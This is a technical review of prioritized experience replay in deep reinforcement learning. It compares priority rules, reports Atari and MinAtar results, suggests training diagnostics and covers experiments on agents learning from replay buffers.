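Recent experiments suggest that large errors can be worth replaying once the targets are more reliable. Pleiss and colleagues compared the target network's target for each transition with the one that the current network would give. Their method draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half where the two targets agree best. They tested it with DQN on four MinAtar games, with five runs per game:

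| How the agent chose transitions | Normalized score over training, compared with uniform DQN |
|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | −9.4% |
| Largest errors from a double-size uniform batch | −73.7% |
| Best agreement from a double-size uniform batch | +44.0% |
| Prioritized replay, then best agreement | +82.7% |

On its own, prioritized replay was slightly worse than uniform replay, but it was better once the agent left out transitions with conflicting targets, which fits Kumar and colleagues' argument. However, agreement between the two networks shows only that a target is up to date, not that it is correct. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that both networks can be wrong in the same way. With the one-in-a-hundred gamble, for example, both would converge to 3.30.

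Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested how such biased values affect whole games. While training agents on five MinAtar games, they subtracted 30 from each positive reward with a probability of 2% and otherwise added 0.61, so the average stayed the same. They used Double DQN with α = 0.6 and β rising from 0.4 toward 1, and tested the agents on the original games.

A reward of 1 usually becomes 1.61 and rarely becomes −29. According to the single-state formula, at β = 0.4 the agent would value this reward at about −0.04 instead of 1, so scoring a point would seem slightly worse than doing nothing. Bootstrapping would then add up the shortfalls from all the later points. Taking the maximum over actions would not correct this, because every way of scoring has the same bias.

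The table gives the average test return over training. In the last column, the agent still used priorities to choose which kind of situation to replay, but then trained on a random stored transition with a similar screen and the same action.

| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | Priority for the situation, random outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
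| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Prioritized replay did far worse than uniform replay in four of the five games. Drawing the outcomes at random removed most of the damage, which suggests that the main problem was drawing losses too often rather than replaying certain situations more. The formula does not obviously explain why Breakout was unaffected.

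A better-tuned agent might have lost less. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof chose the learning rates on the original games and did not adjust them for the rare losses. They also did not test β = 1 throughout training in MinAtar, although this nearly closed the gap between prioritized replay and random outcomes in the task with the safe and risky paths. Still, the result is a strong reason not to use the standard schedule where rare losses are large. It also contradicts the idea that prioritized replay makes agents chase rewards, since here it led them to avoid scoring.

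### Signs to watch during training

The cheapest check is to compare the agent's largest estimate with the highest value that is possible. If no reward exceeds r_max, the limit is r_max / (1 − γ). For an episode of at most T steps, it is lower:

r_max · (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the discounted return of a 50-step episode can't exceed 39.5. If the only reward is a single 1 at the end, as in the chain, the limit is 1. If rewards are never negative, true values can't fall below 0.

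An auditor should log the largest and smallest estimates throughout the run, because extreme values may return to normal before it ends. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded theirs every 50,000 to 100,000 frames. If an estimate passes the limit, something is wrong, but an estimate can also be wrong while staying well below it, as the gamble's estimate of 3.30 is with a limit of 100.

Comparing estimates with actual returns can catch these smaller errors. The auditor saves a set of states from ordinary episodes, restarts the environment from each one and lets the agent play without random exploration. The average discounted return should be close to the estimate for the first action. Returns from normal training episodes work less well, because exploration usually lowers them and could make an accurate estimate look too high.

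Measuring the average payoff of a gamble with rare rewards takes many plays. The gamble's outcomes have a standard deviation of about 10, so the average of 100 plays has a standard error of 1.0. With 1,000 plays the standard error falls to 0.3, which is small enough to distinguish 3.30 from 1. The auditor should also compare the gaps between the actions' values, since the agent chooses actions based on these gaps.

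To see how far an error has spread, the auditor can keep a fixed set of probe states and record their values at regular intervals. A useful set contains:

- the state just before a rare reward or loss
- states 5, 20 and 50 steps earlier on the same path
- states that look similar but do not lead to the reward
- states that have nothing to do with it

If the values rise one after another along the path, each a little lower than the next, bootstrapping is probably spreading them. This is not a problem if the value at the end is correct. If the values of similar-looking states rise at the same time, the shared network is the likelier cause. A rise in those states' replay counts soon afterward would fit the feedback loop that Panahi and colleagues proposed for the chain.

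A short experiment can test directly whether the shared network spreads the error. The auditor copies the agent, trains the copy a few hundred times on the rewarded transition alone with its target held fixed, and then measures the values of the probe states again. Bootstrapping can't change those values in this test, so any change comes from the shared weights.

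## Choosing a priority rule: surprise, reward, uncertainty or none

Prioritized replay can distort an agent's value estimates and spread the error to other states, so it is only worth using if the agent learns faster or ends up with a better score. It usually brings one of these benefits on Atari games but mostly doesn't on small control problems and simulated robots. The reasons for this difference help a designer decide whether to prioritize.

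### The case for prioritizing

Schaul and colleagues scored each agent's best policy on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%:

| Agent | Replay | Median score | Games above human level | Games where it beat uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 49 games | uniform | 48% | 15 | – |
| DQN, 49 games | rank-based | 106% | 25 | 41 |
| Double DQN, 57 games | uniform | 111% | 30 | – |
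| Double DQN, 57 games | rank-based | 113% | 33 | 38 |
| Double DQN, 57 games | proportional | 128% | 33 | 42 |

The size of the gain depended on the agent. Rank-based priority more than doubled DQN's median score but raised a well-tuned Double DQN's median by only 2 percentage points. Proportional priority raised the same Double DQN's median by 17 points and its mean from 418% to 551%, although one game, Video Pinball, dominates the mean.

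Prioritization also reduced training time. The agent with proportional priority matched Double DQN's median performance after 38% of the usual training, and the one with rank-based priority after 47%. The difference was clear in games such as Battlezone, Zaxxon and Frostbite, where an agent with uniform replay plays for a long time before its score rises. In a later test on ten Atari games, Fujimoto and colleagues found that adding prioritized replay to Double DQN improved the final score by 15% in the median game.

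More support comes from *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), which combined six improvements to DQN in one agent and then removed them one at a time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prioritized replay was among the most important components, along with multi-step targets, which add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. Removing either one greatly reduced performance on Atari. The book cautions that later work found the components can interact differently on smaller benchmarks.

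Rainbow's result is not direct evidence for TD-error priority, because the agent measured surprise differently. Its network predicts a probability distribution over returns for each action, and the priority is the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the predicted and target distributions. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this may cope better with randomness, because the mismatch can keep falling even when returns are random. For the coin flip between +1 and −1, it falls from about 3.2 with an untrained, uniform prediction to 0.69 with a perfect one. It doesn't reach zero because each stored flip records only one of the two outcomes.

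Prioritized replay is also popular. *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) lists 12 leading agents on the Atari benchmark since 2015, and ten of them use prioritized replay. An eleventh, Dreamer-v3, uses uniform replay because it is easier to implement, though its developers found that prioritizing improved performance. The twelfth has no replay buffer. The list covers only successful Atari agents, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

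### The case against

In simulated robot control, prioritized replay didn't improve the TD3 agent's scores, and earlier studies that Fujimoto and colleagues cite had also found no benefit.

Panahi and colleagues ran the most careful comparison on small problems. They tested DQN with uniform replay and with prioritized variants on Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Cliffworld (a grid where stepping off a cliff brings a large penalty). They chose the best learning rate for each method using 30 runs per setting, then ran that setting 100 more times with new random seeds. No prioritized variant learned faster than uniform replay on any of the four tasks.

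Although the averages didn't show it, individual runs in Cliffworld collapsed less often with TD-error priority than with uniform replay. Runs with uniform replay collapsed occasionally, even late in training. The rare event in this task is a loss, so if prioritization caused the improvement, it did so by replaying a bad outcome.

On a 50-state chain, prioritized replay learned accurate values faster when the agent only had to predict them. Panahi and colleagues also turned this chain into a control task, in which the agent had to learn which way to move. With values stored in a table, uniform replay did better than simple prioritization and about as well as the full published algorithm. With neural networks, the results of 50 runs overlapped too much to rank the methods.

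Pleiss and colleagues report a different result on two of the same tasks. They ran each method 20 times and counted the steps an agent needed to reach a set score. Their figures imply that standard prioritized replay needed about 10% fewer steps than uniform replay on Acrobot, 13% fewer on CartPole and 20% fewer on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. But they used the same settings for every method, so the learning rate may have suited one method better than another. Panahi and colleagues' result is stronger because they tuned the settings and did more runs.

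### Why the results differ

A likely reason is that uniform replay already repeats each transition many times. Panahi and colleagues' control agents drew a batch of 64 after every step, so they replayed each transition 64 times on average, compared with 8 times for DQN on Atari. At a learning rate of 0.1 and with a fixed target, 8 updates leave 43% of an error, while 64 updates leave 0.1%. Their buffer was also small, which left prioritization little delay to remove. With a full buffer of 10,000 transitions, uniform replay takes about 156 steps on average to first sample a rare rewarded transition, compared with 125,000 steps with DQN's buffer.

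The chain experiments fit this explanation. The prediction agents drew batches of 8 and benefited from prioritization, and in the control version, Panahi and colleagues saw a clear advantage for prioritized replay only with small batches. But they didn't set out to test the number of replays, and batch size also affects the noise in each update.

The loss functions also differ. The original Atari agents clipped rewards and TD errors, while TD3 trains on squared error, which makes prioritized replay overweight outliers. The tasks differ too. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that some Atari games have sparse rewards or long delays before a reward, which is where carrying information backward quickly should help most.

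Before adding priorities, a designer can work out how long uniform replay would take to draw the rarest important transition. If the buffer holds N transitions and the agent draws b of them per environment step on average, the first replay comes after about N/b steps. If that is short compared with the length of training, a well-tuned uniform agent is the better starting point. It is also simpler, because the full prioritized algorithm has six additional settings by Panahi and colleagues' count.

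### Correcting the pull of outliers

Fujimoto and colleagues used their equivalence theorem to design a replacement, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP). It uses the Huber loss with a threshold of 1, has no importance-sampling weights, and draws each transition in proportion to

max(|δ|^α, 1)

All transitions with errors below 1 get the same priority, so the agent treats small errors as it would under uniform replay. For errors above 1, the priority restores part of the difference between large and very large errors that the Huber loss removes. The equivalent loss raises these errors to the power 1 + α, which is at most 2 when α is at most 1. The minimum priority also keeps transitions with tiny errors from dropping out of training. At α = 0.6, a transition with an error of 100 is only about 16 times as likely to be sampled as one with an error of 0.

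The Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL) gives the same average update with uniform sampling. It needs only a few lines of code in the loss function and no priorities.

LAP and PAL are the pair that scored about equally in simulated robot control. On Humanoid, TD3 scored 7,856 with LAP and 8,266 with PAL, compared with 6,438 with its usual loss. On Atari, however, it mattered which transitions the agent drew:

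| Added to Double DQN, ten Atari games | Mean gain over uniform replay | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prioritized replay | 38% | 15% |
| LAP | 148% | 24% |
| PAL | 20% | 7% |

LAP beat standard prioritized replay in nine of the ten games. A few games account for much of its average gain, as the gap between the mean and median shows. PAL scored below standard prioritized replay in six games, so a better loss function couldn't fully replace prioritized sampling on Atari.

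LAP has a cost when the outliers are real. For the one-in-a-hundred chance of 100, the pushes balance at α = 0.6 when

0.01 · (100 − Q)^0.6 = 0.99 · Q

which gives an estimate of 0.16, when the true value is 1. LAP therefore replaces the overestimate of 3.30 with an underestimate, and it treats rare losses the same way, valuing a 1% risk of losing 100 at −0.16.

The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer divides them all by 100, every error in the gamble falls below 1, and LAP becomes uniform replay with squared error, which gives the correct estimate but no prioritization. Logging the share of transitions with errors above 1 is a useful way to check whether LAP is still prioritizing.

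### Separating noise from what the agent can still learn

Unlearnable noise keeps TD errors large, so several rules are designed to estimate how much the agent can still learn from a transition. Schaul and colleagues considered prioritizing transitions by how much their error had changed since their last replay. A coin flip would get low priority because its error hardly changes. In preliminary experiments this worked no better than prioritizing by the error itself, but they note that their nearly deterministic games were a poor test. The measure is also noisy because the change in error depends on everything else the agent replayed in the meantime.

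Another option is to average out the noise. Panahi and colleagues' expected prioritized replay (EPER) trains a second estimator, h, to predict the average TD error for each state and action. It moves h a little toward each sampled error δ and uses the absolute value of h as the priority. For a coin flip with a correct estimate of 0, the errors of +1 and −1 average out, so the priority goes to 0. Some learning algorithms already train such an estimator to keep their updates stable, so they get the priority with no additional work.

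EPER should also avoid the bias toward rare outcomes. It gives every outcome of the same action in the same state the same priority, so the wins in the one-in-a-hundred gamble are drawn no more often than their share of the data. This requires the second estimator to be accurate, but a neural network may confuse states that look similar.

EPER's results were modest. In the chain with a noisy final reward, it did better than simple TD-error priority but was less robust than the full published algorithm. It did poorly in the control version of the chain when the agent used a table, and it tied with uniform replay on the four control tasks. Its best result came in Cliffworld, where it had noticeably fewer collapses than the other methods. Panahi and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't explain why uniform replay is so hard to beat.

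Carrasco-Davis and colleagues take a more elaborate approach in Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER). Their Atari agent has ten output heads, each of which predicts a distribution of returns and trains on a random half of the sampled transitions. For each transition, the program computes two quantities:

- E, the squared gap between the target and the heads' average prediction, plus the variance between the heads
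- A, the variance of the return distribution that the heads predict on average

E stands for what the agent could still learn, and A for randomness that training can't remove. The priority is

½ · log(1 + E / A)

This formula comes from a simple estimation problem. If an agent's belief about an unknown mean has variance E and each observation has variance A, the formula gives the information gained from one observation. If the agent is equally uncertain about the means of two data sources, a sample from the less noisy one provides more information. Using E alone gave unsatisfactory results in practice.

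Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and receives 1. If the heads agree, E is 1, A is 0.01 and the priority is 2.31. A coin flip whose distribution the agent already knows also has a TD error of size 1, but its A is 1, so its priority is only 0.35. TD-error priority treats the two alike. UPER still gives the coin flip some priority because E includes the gap between the prediction and the one recorded outcome.

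That gap causes a problem when outcomes are skewed. For the one-in-a-hundred gamble, A is 99 once the agent knows the true distribution. A win has a gap of 99 and a priority of 2.30, while a miss has a gap of 1 and a priority of 0.005. So UPER gives a win 458 times the priority of a miss, compared with 99 times under TD-error priority. By this calculation, UPER replays transitions with symmetric noise less but oversamples rare outcomes more than TD-error priority does at the same α. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used only symmetric noise in their five-action test, so they couldn't have seen this effect there.

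In their tests with the five actions, UPER learned about as accurately as a priority based on the true distance between the estimate and the average, which an agent normally can't know. It did better than a rule that favors actions with few updates, because that rule ignores how much longer noisy actions take to learn. In the noisy maze, UPER learned faster than TD-error priority over 300 runs.

On 57 Atari games, UPER had a higher median score than standard prioritized replay throughout training. It also beat an agent that had the same ten heads but used TD-error priority, which was the most informative comparison. Its largest gains were in games such as Asterix and Chopper Command, and its losses were smaller, for example in Breakout and Krull. Each result averages only three runs. The games are nearly deterministic, so random rewards probably don't explain the gain, though changing targets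 also add noise.

The ensemble needs more computation than a single network of the same type. In a timing test on the game Pong, each iteration took 12% longer on a graphics processor and 60% longer on an ordinary processor.

### Replaying the end of the episode first

Even without noise, a large TD error can come from a wrong target. Pleiss and colleagues address this with Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay (ReaPER). It assumes that a target is less trustworthy when the steps after it still have large errors. The reliability of step t in an episode is

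R_t = 1 − (sum of |δ| over all later steps) / (sum of |δ| over the whole episode)

and the priority is R_t^ω · |δ_t|^α, where ω controls how strongly reliability counts.

If an episode has four steps, each with an error of 1, and both exponents are 1, TD-error priority gives each step 25% of the episode's draws. ReaPER gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in order. The last step gets the most because its target is the actual final reward, not an estimate. Once the agent has learned that step, the third step becomes fully reliable and gets half of the draws. The method works backward through the episode, as Lin's replay did in 1992, but skips steps the agent already predicts well.

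Pleiss and colleagues prove that this rule reduces value errors faster than standard prioritized replay if the error in each target is no larger than the sum of the later TD errors. They found no violations of this condition in Blind Cliffwalks of 4 to 10 steps. But the Cliffwalk has no randomness, so the check doesn't cover the cases where the condition is most doubtful. The errors stored in the buffer can also be out of date, which makes the computed reliability wrong even if the condition holds for the true errors.

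A random final reward is a problem for ReaPER. If an episode has ten well-learned steps with errors of 0.01 each and ends in a coin flip with an error of 1, the reliability of the first ten steps never exceeds 0.1, however accurate their targets are, so the agent mostly replays coin flips. A smaller ω weakens this effect, but it also weakens the correction for bad targets.

ReaPER reached the set score in 17% fewer steps than standard prioritized replay on Acrobot, 33% fewer on CartPole and 21% fewer on LunarLander. On ten selected Atari games, it beat standard prioritized replay on eight and tied on two, with a median peak score 23% higher. When the agent could see only part of the game state, the advantage grew to 35%. Peak scores record only each agent's best result, so they don't show whether an agent later got worse.

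The Atari comparison with uniform replay is harder to believe. ReaPER's median peak score was 230% higher, which implies that standard prioritized replay scored well over twice as much as uniform replay. That gap is far larger than in the earlier Double DQN tests, so the uniform agent may have been unusually weak. ReaPER also needs episodes that end, because it measures reliability from the final step. For an episode still in progress, the program substitutes the largest error sum of any episode in the buffer.

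### Rules that favor reward by design

All the rules so far ignore whether an outcome was good or bad. Other rules deliberately favor good outcomes, and they match the common description of prioritized replay much better than the original method does.

The simplest priority rule reserves part of each batch for rewarded transitions. In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) kept transitions with a positive reward in a separate pool, then drew a fixed fraction of every batch from that pool and the rest from all other transitions. *Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games* (2018) did the same with a fraction of 25%, or 64 of the 256 transitions in each batch.

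If rewarded transitions make up 1% of the buffer and 25% of the samples, the agent draws each of them 33 times as often as an unrewarded one. For the one-in-a-hundred gamble, minimizing squared error without importance-sampling weights then gives an estimate of 25, although the true value is 1. If the rare outcome is a loss of 100, both outcomes belong to the ordinary pool and the estimate is the correct −1. The rule therefore overestimates the value of rare gains but, unlike TD-error priority, does not distort the value of rare losses.

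A fixed share also doesn't decline as the agent learns, so a rewarded transition stays in the favored pool until it leaves the buffer, even if the agent already predicts the reward perfectly. When rewards are common, a fixed share favors unrewarded transitions instead. If 90% of transitions earn a reward but only 25% of draws go to them, the agent draws each unrewarded transition 27 times as often as each rewarded one.

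A milder version gives extra priority to positive TD errors. Schaul and colleagues tried this without a clear result. They argued that an outcome can fall short of expectations in many ways but exceed them in only one, so positive surprises may be more informative. The risk is that even symmetric noise makes an action look better than it is. For a coin flip, with squared error, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling the priority of positive errors gives a calculated estimate of 0.09 instead of 0.

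A designer can also prioritize by the return that followed a step, or by the agent's estimate of it. *Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration* (2020) describes an agent that starts from one demonstration and has two buffers, one for successful trajectories and one for unsuccessful ones with high value estimates. An unsuccessful attempt can have a high estimate if it passes through situations like those in the demonstration. The paper speculates that selecting by value estimate retains these promising attempts better than selecting by TD error. However, once the agent had collected enough successes of its own, replaying the unsuccessful attempts hindered it.

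Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, went further and changed both the priority and the update. Their method works with actor-critic agents, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates the value V(s) of each state. The buffer stores the discounted return R that followed each action. Both the priority and the strength of the update depend on

max(R − V(s), 0)

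Suppose V(s) is 2 at the junction. A stored left turn that led to a return of 5 has priority 3, and replaying it raises both V(s) and the probability of turning left. A stored turn with a return of 1 has priority 0, and replaying it would change nothing. A rule that used the absolute gap between the return and V(s) would give the second turn a priority of 1, and replaying it would lower V(s).

Self-imitation's bias toward success therefore comes mainly from its update. With uniform sampling, it would still learn only from returns that exceed the value estimate. The priority just avoids wasting samples on transitions that have no effect.

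The motivating example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. An ordinary actor-critic agent often picked up the key by chance but didn't learn to do so reliably. With self-imitation, it learned this soon after the first success and could then explore from there to the door. Oh and colleagues report better results on several Atari games that are hard to explore and better overall performance across 49 games.

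The justification for self-imitation holds only in a deterministic environment. There, the agent can repeat any return it has achieved, so the best possible value must be at least that high. In the one-in-a-hundred gamble, a single win would count as proof that the action is worth 100, and misses would not affect the replayed updates. The agent's ordinary updates on new experience lower the estimate again, so the final value depends on the balance between the two kinds of update. Oh and colleagues make four self-imitation updates for every ordinary one.

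Self-imitation can also get stuck on small rewards that are easy to reach. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this risk. One of their test environments has a key, a door, a treasure and two apples worth 1 each, and an agent that keeps imitating its early success with the apples may take longer to find the treasure.

### Replay in animals

Researchers have recorded something similar to experience replay in rodents. While an animal rests or sleeps, its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, reactivates sequences from past experience. Schaul and colleagues cite studies in which sequences associated with reward recurred more often, and others that suggest the same for experiences with large TD errors. They cite one of these studies, by Singer and Frank (2009), as evidence that surprising experiences are replayed more and that rats replay positive surprises more than negative ones.

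These findings don't show that the brain prioritizes replay by TD error, the rule from deep reinforcement learning. A reward that an animal didn't fully expect is also a positive surprise, so more replay after reward fits reward-based priority equally well. To tell the two rules apart, experiments need outcomes that are surprising but bad, or good but fully expected.

In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a third possibility, in which the value of replaying an experience is the product of gain and need. Gain is how much more reward the animal would earn in a state because the update improves its choice there. Need is how often it expects to visit that state, with later visits discounted.

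At the junction, suppose turning right is worth 2.6 and the estimate for turning left is 2.0. Raising the left estimate to 2.5 gains nothing, because right is still better. Raising it to 3.7 gains 1.1, the difference in value between left and right. Lowering an estimate can also produce a gain. If the agent prefers left at an estimate of 3.7 and then learns that left is worth only 2.0, switching to right gains 0.6. Surprise therefore matters only if it changes what the agent does, and only in places it will visit again. TD-error priority accounts for neither condition, which is one reason it can use many replays on corrections that don't change behaviour.

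### Matching the rule to the task

No study has compared all these rules on the same tasks with equal tuning. The table combines the rules' measured results with the calculated estimates for gambles and coin flips.

| Conditions | Rule to try first | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Small buffer, many replays per transition or frequent rewards | Uniform replay | Slow if important transitions are rare in a large buffer |
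| Large buffer, sparse rewards, nearly deterministic outcomes | Proportional TD error with importance-sampling weights | Oversamples noise and repeats updates toward wrong targets |
| Large errors that come mostly from the network | LAP, or PAL if sampling makes no difference | Undervalues real but rare gains and losses |
| Symmetric noise and enough computing power for an ensemble | UPER | Oversamples rare outcomes when rewards are skewed |
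| Skewed random rewards | Uniform replay, or EPER if uniform replay is too slow | EPER has shown no consistent gain over uniform replay |
| Episodes that end, with delayed but predictable rewards | ReaPER | A random final reward makes earlier steps look unreliable |
| Deterministic task where the agent rarely repeats its first success | Self-imitation or a fixed share of rewarded transitions | Treats luck as skill and can fixate on small, easy rewards |

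## Testing whether behaviour follows the buffer or the current policy

Whichever priority rule an agent uses, it trains largely on actions that older versions of its policy chose. An agent that used to turn left at the junction and now turns right still has a buffer full of left turns, and it keeps training on them. An experimenter can test whether its later behaviour depends mostly on these stored turns or on its current policy by changing one and holding the other fixed. A good test also separates two effects of the current policy, whose network is the starting point for the next update and whose actions determine what enters the buffer.

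### Swapping buffers and networks

The test needs two saved agents with different habits, each with its own buffer. They can be one agent before and after a change, or two agents from separate runs. The experimenter trains a copy of each network on each buffer, without adding new experience. After a fixed number of updates, each of the four copies plays with exploration switched off, and the experimenter counts how often it turns left. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

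| Left turns after training | Buffer of the agent that turned left | Buffer of the agent that turned right |
|---|---|---|
| Network that turned left | 95% | 20% |
| Network that turned right | 85% | 5% |

Changing the buffer moves the rate by about 78 points on average, compared with about 13 for changing the network, so behaviour here mostly follows the buffer. In a second set of runs, the copies act and store what they experience, which shows how much new data changes this result.

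With prioritized replay, a swapped buffer also contains priorities based on the other network's errors. The experimenter should recompute them for the receiving network, which takes one pass over the buffer. The runs in which an agent keeps its own buffer are necessary controls, because training on a fixed buffer can ruin an agent's performance even if the agent collected all the data itself.

### How long old behaviour stays in the buffer

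Suppose the agent changed its behaviour 250,000 steps ago and its buffer holds a million transitions. The new transitions have replaced the 250,000 oldest, and the other 750,000 predate the change. Under uniform replay, 75% of the training data still comes from the old behaviour. That share falls steadily, to 50% at 500,000 steps after the change and zero at a million. With DQN's 8 draws per step, the agent replays each transition that was in the buffer at the time of the change another 4 times on average.

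Fedus and colleagues measure age in network updates, not environment steps. DQN updates its network once every four steps, so a change that happened 250,000 steps ago is 62,500 updates old.

Old data can affect a single decision for longer. Suppose the agent reaches the junction once every 100 steps, and exploration makes it take its less preferred turn on 5% of visits. The buffer then holds 10,000 visits. After 250,000 steps of preferring right, it still contains 7,250 left turns, and 73% of the updates at the junction adjust the value of left. Once the buffer has turned over completely, it contains only 500 left turns, which gives the agent little evidence for detecting that left has become the better choice.

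Prioritization changes the share of draws that go to old data. In the table below, all old transitions share one error size and all new transitions share another, with α = 0.6. The last two columns also account for the importance-sampling weights.

| Errors | Old share of draws | Old share of total weight, β = 0.4 | Old share of total weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 times as large on new data | 43% | 57% | 75% |
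| 10 times as large on old data | 92% | 87% | 75% |

New data often has larger errors, and it enters the buffer with the highest priority. If every new transition gets an early first replay, these first replays make up one in eight of DQN's draws, which alone lowers the share of draws from old data from 75% to about 66%. But noise or a shift in the agent's estimates can give old transitions high priorities too, so prioritization can either speed up or slow down the move to new data. The log of source policies shows which happened in a given run.

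### The case for the buffer

If an agent keeps its values in a table, replay can't change its estimate for an action that the buffer doesn't contain.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, turned this observation into a theorem. They treat the buffer as a decision problem of its own, in which an action leads to each next state as often as it did in the stored data:

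p(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / Σ N(s, a, s″)

N counts the stored transitions of each kind, and the sum runs over all next states s″. In this problem, taking an action that is missing from the buffer ends the episode with a reward equal to the agent's initial estimate for that action. The theorem states that tabular Q-learning with uniform sampling converges to the optimal values for this problem. The current policy does not appear in the result.

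The buffer can determine an agent's behaviour without the agent copying what the buffer contains. If a buffer holds 100 plays of the one-in-a-hundred gamble and 3 of them happen to be wins, the agent learns a value of 3 instead of 1, however long it trains. If the buffer contains no right turns and the initial estimate for right is 5, the agent turns right whenever left is worth less than 5, because no replay can lower that estimate.

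With prioritized replay and squared error, the agent solves a distorted version of the problem defined by the buffer. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, its estimate of 3.30 for the gamble would be correct if the win came up 3.3% of the time instead of 1%. This follows from the balance of pushes calculated earlier, not from the theorem, which covers only uniform draws.

The theorem assumes a table of values, a fixed buffer and unlimited training. A working agent instead replays each transition a limited number of times from a buffer that keeps changing, and its network also estimates the values of actions that were never stored in the buffer.

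### The case for current behaviour

An agent's current behaviour determines what enters the buffer next, and so which errors later updates can correct. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that an agent training on fixed data can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, because it collects no new experience.

The current network also affects the targets of old transitions. In double Q-learning, it picks the next action used in the target. The stored left turn had a target of 3.7 when the best action in the corridor was worth 3.0. If the agent now prefers a different action there, which the target network values at 4.0, the target for the same turn is 4.6. An old transition can therefore train the agent on the value of its current behaviour from the next step onward.

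Both arguments are based on how the algorithm works, but they predict different results when two agents train on the same data and only one of them acts. If the buffer determines behaviour, the two agents should perform about equally well.

### Two agents, one buffer

Fujimoto and colleagues tried this with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted for a million steps, and both it and a passive agent trained on the buffer it filled. Over five random seeds, the passive agent did much worse than the acting agent in every trial, and the passive agent's value estimates were unstable.

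In two variations, the passive agent learned from a finished dataset of a million transitions. One dataset came from an agent with five times as much random noise in its actions, to cover more situations, and the other came from a trained expert. The passive agent performed poorly with both. With the expert's data, it soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their values, and it failed to learn the task.

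A two-state example in the same paper shows how good data can lead to bad behaviour. The agent earns a reward of 1 for action A in the first state and nothing otherwise. The stored data contains the optimal behaviour, which alternates between A in the first state and B in the second. The learning method estimates an action's value in one state from its value in other states. At γ = 0.99, it values A at 50.25 and B at 49.75 in both states, so the agent always chooses A, even though the data contains no instance of A in the second state.

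Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on 57 Atari games with pairs of Double DQN agents. The two agents in each pair started from different random weights but trained on identical batches in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the values of some actions, and the overestimation grew during training.

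Ostrovski and colleagues then tested possible causes, mostly on four games with at least five seeds each:

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains toward the acting agent's targets | No more overestimation than the acting agent, but only a small gain in performance |
| It makes more updates on the same data | Performance gets worse |
| The acting agent takes more random actions | Performance improves relative to the acting agent |
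| The passive agent draws from a larger buffer | It falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
| 10% to 20% of its training data is its own | The gap shrinks substantially |
| 50% of its training data is its own | The gap disappears |

The result in the first row makes the bootstrap argument less important. The passive agent failed in all but the easiest games, even when it received exactly the targets from which the acting agent learned to play. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. They blame gaps in the data, which the network fills with wrong guesses. An agent discovers these mistakes by acting on its guesses, which the passive agent never does.

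Another of their experiments more closely resembles an ordinary agent replaying its own past. They trained an agent, then made two copies with identical weights. One copy stopped learning but kept acting, and the other trained on the data it produced. In all but the easiest games, the second copy quickly lost its ability to play, even though it started as a good player and trained on the behaviour of the same policy. When they froze the buffer instead, performance fell similarly but more slowly. Performance declined even when the copy fitted the returns that had followed each stored action, without bootstrapping. Replaying successful experience therefore does not guarantee that an agent will keep behaving successfully.

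The 10% to 20% figure can be used to estimate how soon new behaviour can stabilize an agent after a change. Under uniform replay, new transitions make up that share of a million-transition buffer after 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The estimate is rough because an agent's past behaviour probably resembles its present behaviour more than another agent's does.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also found that agents trained on one policy's Atari data did worse than both that policy and a DQN agent that could act in the game. But passive learning can work when the data covers the problem. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, DDPG learned two small control tasks well from 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour.

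Fujimoto and colleagues also built an agent, BCQ, that avoids the problem by choosing only actions similar to those in the data. Its behaviour therefore follows the buffer by design, while DQN has no such restriction. BCQ was the only agent they tested that matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task.

None of the passive agents in this comparison used TD-error priority. Prioritization would not fill the gaps in the buffer, because it can only repeat actions already stored there.

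### One buffer, a fresh network

The opposite swap keeps the stored experience and replaces the network. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm on a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to run. An agent that made 9 updates per step learned poorly. They gave its buffer to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance across ten runs.

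The failing agent had thus stored enough useful experience, but its network could no longer learn from it. The swap shows that two agents can start from the same stored experience and behave very differently because of their networks' histories. The new agent also collected its own data after the swap, so its success doesn't show that the old buffer was sufficient by itself.

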